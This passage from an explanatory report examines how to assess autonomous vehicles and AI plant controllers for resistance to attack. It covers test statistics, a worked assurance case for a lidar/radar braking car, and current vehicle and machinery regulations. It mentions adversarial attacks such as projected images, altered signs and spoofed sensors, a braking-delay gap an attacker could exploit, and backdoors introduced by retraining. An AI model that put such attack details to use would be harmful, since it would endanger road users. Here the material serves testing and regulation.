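The limit applies only to the attacks and conditions in the trials. If 60 of the 300 trials took place at night, the limit for night driving alone is 4.9%, and an attacker can choose to attack at night. If only six took place at night in the rain, the limit for those conditions is 39%.

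Repeated trials may also not be independent. Suppose the testers printed ten patterns and tried each one 30 times. If a pattern either always works or never works, the 300 trials count as only ten, and the limit rises to 26%.

Even a true attack success rate of 1% may be too high. At that rate, someone with a projector beside a road where robotaxis drive by 100 times a night would have a 63% chance of fooling at least one on the first night.

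Sellers can also test until they get the result they want. A car with a true attack success rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a successful attack, but a seller who runs ten such campaigns has a 40% chance of at least one clean result. The buyer should therefore ask for a test plan dated before the trials, along with the results of every campaign. If engineers fixed a weakness along the way, the final round should include attacks those engineers haven't seen.

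### Why accident-free kilometres say little

The same arithmetic works for ordinary failures. If a fleet drives 100 million kilometres without a certain kind of crash, the rate of such crashes is below 3 per 100 million kilometres with 95% confidence, as long as the roads, weather and software stay much the same.

For an attack, the number of trials, $n$, is the number of times somebody has attempted it. If nobody has, $n$ is 0 and the formula allows any success rate up to 100%, however far the fleet has driven.

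Attackers also choose when to attack. Suppose a car misjudges one junction when the sun is low, and the fleet meets that situation on average once every 50 million kilometres. Over 100 million kilometres, the fleet would meet it twice on average, with a 14% chance of never meeting it. An attacker who knows the weakness can wait at the junction every evening for a car to arrive when the sun is low.

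An operator can make its record more informative by staging harmless attacks without warning its monitoring team. If the team detects all 30 of them, the operator can be 95% confident that the chance of missing another attack of the same kind is below about 10%.

Accident statistics mostly describe separate crashes, but a malicious update could cause thousands of claims in one day. Years without such an event give insurers little basis for pricing it. They can cap the total payout for a single event, which limits their loss without requiring them to estimate how likely the event is.

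### One claim, worked through

Test results need an argument that connects them to the system on sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the "safety case" in the UN rules as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. A security assurance case has the same structure but addresses the threat from attackers, and it should also state any doubts about its argument.

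The example uses the car from the braking calculation, which compares its lidar with its radar.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker who can falsify only the lidar cannot make the car hit a stationary obstacle at up to 20 metres a second on a dry road |
| Argument | The car brakes if the two sensors' distances differ by more than 5 metres, so a hidden error is smaller than that. The safety controller takes over at 50.3 metres, which leaves room for such an error |
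| Evidence | 300 closed-course trials without a collision, braking measurements and an inspection of the wiring |
| Stated doubts | Wet roads, attacks on both sensors at once, and obstacles that reflect radar poorly |

This looks convincing, but a few questions could sink it.

1. **Does the radar report stationary objects?** Some car radars filter them out, because bridges and drain covers would otherwise cause needless braking. The car would then have nothing to compare the lidar with.
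2. **How long must the sensors disagree before the car brakes?** If the answer is half a second, an attacker can add a large error just before the takeover point. The car travels another 10 metres before it responds, which leaves it 3 metres short of the room it needs to stop.
3. **Which false signals did the testers send?** If they used a steady error of 4.9 metres in all 300 trials, they would never have discovered the half-second gap.
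4. **What do the sensors share?** Malware on a common computer could falsify both distances, even with separate wiring.
5. **Has the software changed since the trials?** A new radar filter could invalidate the argument without anyone touching the lidar.

Regulators and buyers can accept a car despite a stated doubt by setting conditions. A regulator can approve it for dry roads only, and a buyer can insist on new trials after any change to the sensors or braking software.

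The main weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe or secure. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe. Someone other than the author should therefore have the job of looking for flaws in the argument.

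### Rules for vehicles in December 2026

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the main security rule for cars in Europe and many other countries. It requires the manufacturer to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for at most three years, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the defences on a real vehicle, focusing on high risks. The manufacturer must also monitor for attacks, report on them at least once a year and equip vehicles to collect forensic data.

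The regulation does not specify how well a vehicle must resist attacks. The authority checks that the manufacturer tested its defences and that the vehicle has the defences described in the documents. The regulation also requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment, which no team can realistically produce because each harmful outcome can happen in so many ways.

The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite signals, malicious messages on the CAN bus and tampering with sensors, but not altered road signs or projected images. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk". However, the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign falls outside that definition. Regulators should decide whether such attacks are covered before they assess a robotaxi.

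The regulation requires the vehicle to counter false satellite signals by verifying that messages are authentic. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no authentication data, so the manufacturer needs another measure, such as checking the position against the map and motion sensors.

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard behind the threat analysis described earlier, appears in Regulation 155 only in a footnote, as an example of what assessors should know about. Following the standard can support an application for approval but doesn't replace the approval.

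UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates and to protect the updates from tampering. A paper on vehicle AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, says a retrained model counts as a new version, which needs fresh validation and a controlled update under Regulation 156.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating vehicle AI through company processes instead of technical requirements. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this would avoid AI test procedures for each product and re-approval of model updates. Without re-approval, companies could fix known weaknesses in a model faster. But retraining can introduce a backdoor or make the model easier to attack, and a company's paperwork would show neither problem, so some independent test should remain.

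The UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185, which is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. GlobalAutoRegs reports that both regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

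Countries are still working out which security incidents companies must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to include any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit among the reportable incidents. The proposal would also delete a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. A company could read that wording as excluding an altered road sign, because altering a sign doesn't involve tampering with a control unit.

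In the US, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. Its guide to vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft UN rules and explained that each country must bring them into its own law, so the June vote doesn't by itself bind American robotaxi companies.

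China has gone furthest towards binding rules for driverless cars. Its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* says the car must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. The authorities will review the company's capabilities and its safety file, and outside testers will run confirmatory tests. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) says these tests combine simulation, closed courses and public roads.

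Using human drivers as the benchmark could set a high standard for resisting attacks. A person still stops at a stop sign with a sticker on it and is unaffected by false lidar pulses, so a car that is fooled by either performs worse than a person. But the benchmark will only help with security if testers include such attacks.

The standard also covers the kind of failure suspected in Wuhan. ifeng reported that the draft completed in June requires a car's onboard systems to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance safely. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. A fully driverless car that has to stop must do so in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is.

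Separate Chinese standards on cybersecurity and software updates have covered applications for new vehicle types since 1 July 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models. The guide also lists a Shanghai rule that operators must send staff to an immobilised driverless test car within 15 minutes. An inspector can check compliance by timing the response.

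### Rules for factories and plants

The EU's current machinery law dates from 2006 and does not explicitly address hacking. Its replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Machines must also collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in software that affects safety, which would help an investigator distinguish tampering from a fault.

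The AI Act will add less to this than lawmakers first planned. A 2026 EU amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the real level of protection depends on what the Commission writes. Cars also fall largely outside the Act's direct requirements.

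The Act can still apply directly to the chlorine dosing line, because it classifies AI systems used as safety components in water supply as high-risk. A component counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, so an optimiser that sets the dose could qualify. The requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 and include protection against data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

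A grace period weakens the new requirements for buyers. A manufacturer that sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until the design changes significantly. Someone who buys a new controller in 2029 should therefore ask when that model first went on sale. If retraining counts as a significant change, AI that retrains every week would lose this exemption the first time it retrains after the deadline.

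The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as PLCs, but generally not cars that come under the EU's vehicle approval rules. As passed in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, including the duties to sell products without known exploitable flaws and to provide security updates. These duties mostly don't apply to older controllers already in a plant unless somebody modifies them substantially.

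Like the joint guidance on AI in plants, IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. One part covers how a supplier develops products, while others list the security functions that a component or whole system needs at each security level. A certificate for a supplier's development process therefore doesn't show that a plant reaches Level 3. Using certified PLCs doesn't show this either, because the network they run on may be badly divided.

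### Process, results and cause

The table compares what the rules ask for, including those not yet in force.

| Rule | Proof of a process | Results under attack | Help in telling attack from fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Certified security management | Sample tests of the manufacturer's own defences | Forensic data |
| UN Regulation 156 | Certified update management | Updates protected from tampering | Records of software versions |
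| ISO/SAE 21434 | Security work from design to retirement | Checks against the company's own goals | Incident response plans |
| IEC 62443 | Secure development and operation | Security functions for a chosen level | Event logs |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment | Control systems that withstand foreseeable attacks | Evidence of software interventions |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Handling of vulnerabilities | No known exploitable flaws at sale | Security logs |
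| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk and quality management | Resistance to poisoning and adversarial inputs | Operating logs |
| UN automated driving rules | Safety management and safety case | Few fixed pass marks | Incident reports |
| China's GB 44721 | Company review and safety file | Driving tests and safe handling of lost contact | Driving data, under a companion standard |

Most of these rules are strongest in the first column. Regulators have good reasons for this, because new attacks appear faster than new laws, and a published list of test attacks would encourage manufacturers to defend against little else. The World Economic Forum article on AI in the physical world counts more than 30 overlapping safety and security standards, most of them designed for predictable systems without AI. Dede and colleagues recommended checking AI models and data throughout their life, which requires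 a continuing process.

A company can follow every required security process and still sell a car that brakes for a projected image of a pedestrian. Regulators could keep the process rules and also test how products respond to attacks. Independent testers would choose the attacks, keep them secret until the test and change them each year. Regulators would have to set a pass mark, such as no dangerous response in 300 varied trials, and publish enough about the test conditions for buyers to know what a pass covers.

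China's requirement that cars handle lost contact safely can be assessed largely without knowing what caused the loss. A car that can reach the roadside on its own is safer whether a jammer, a software error or a broken cable cut the link, and a tester can check this ability by disconnecting the link. The requirement doesn't help if an intruder keeps the link working and sends false advice.

The last column is the weakest. The rules produce useful records, but none requires a test of whether investigators can identify an attack from them. A regulator could run such a test by giving a company's investigators the records of 20 staged events, half attacks and half faults, without saying which are which. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The faults should include some that look like attacks, and investigators should be allowed to answer "undetermined".
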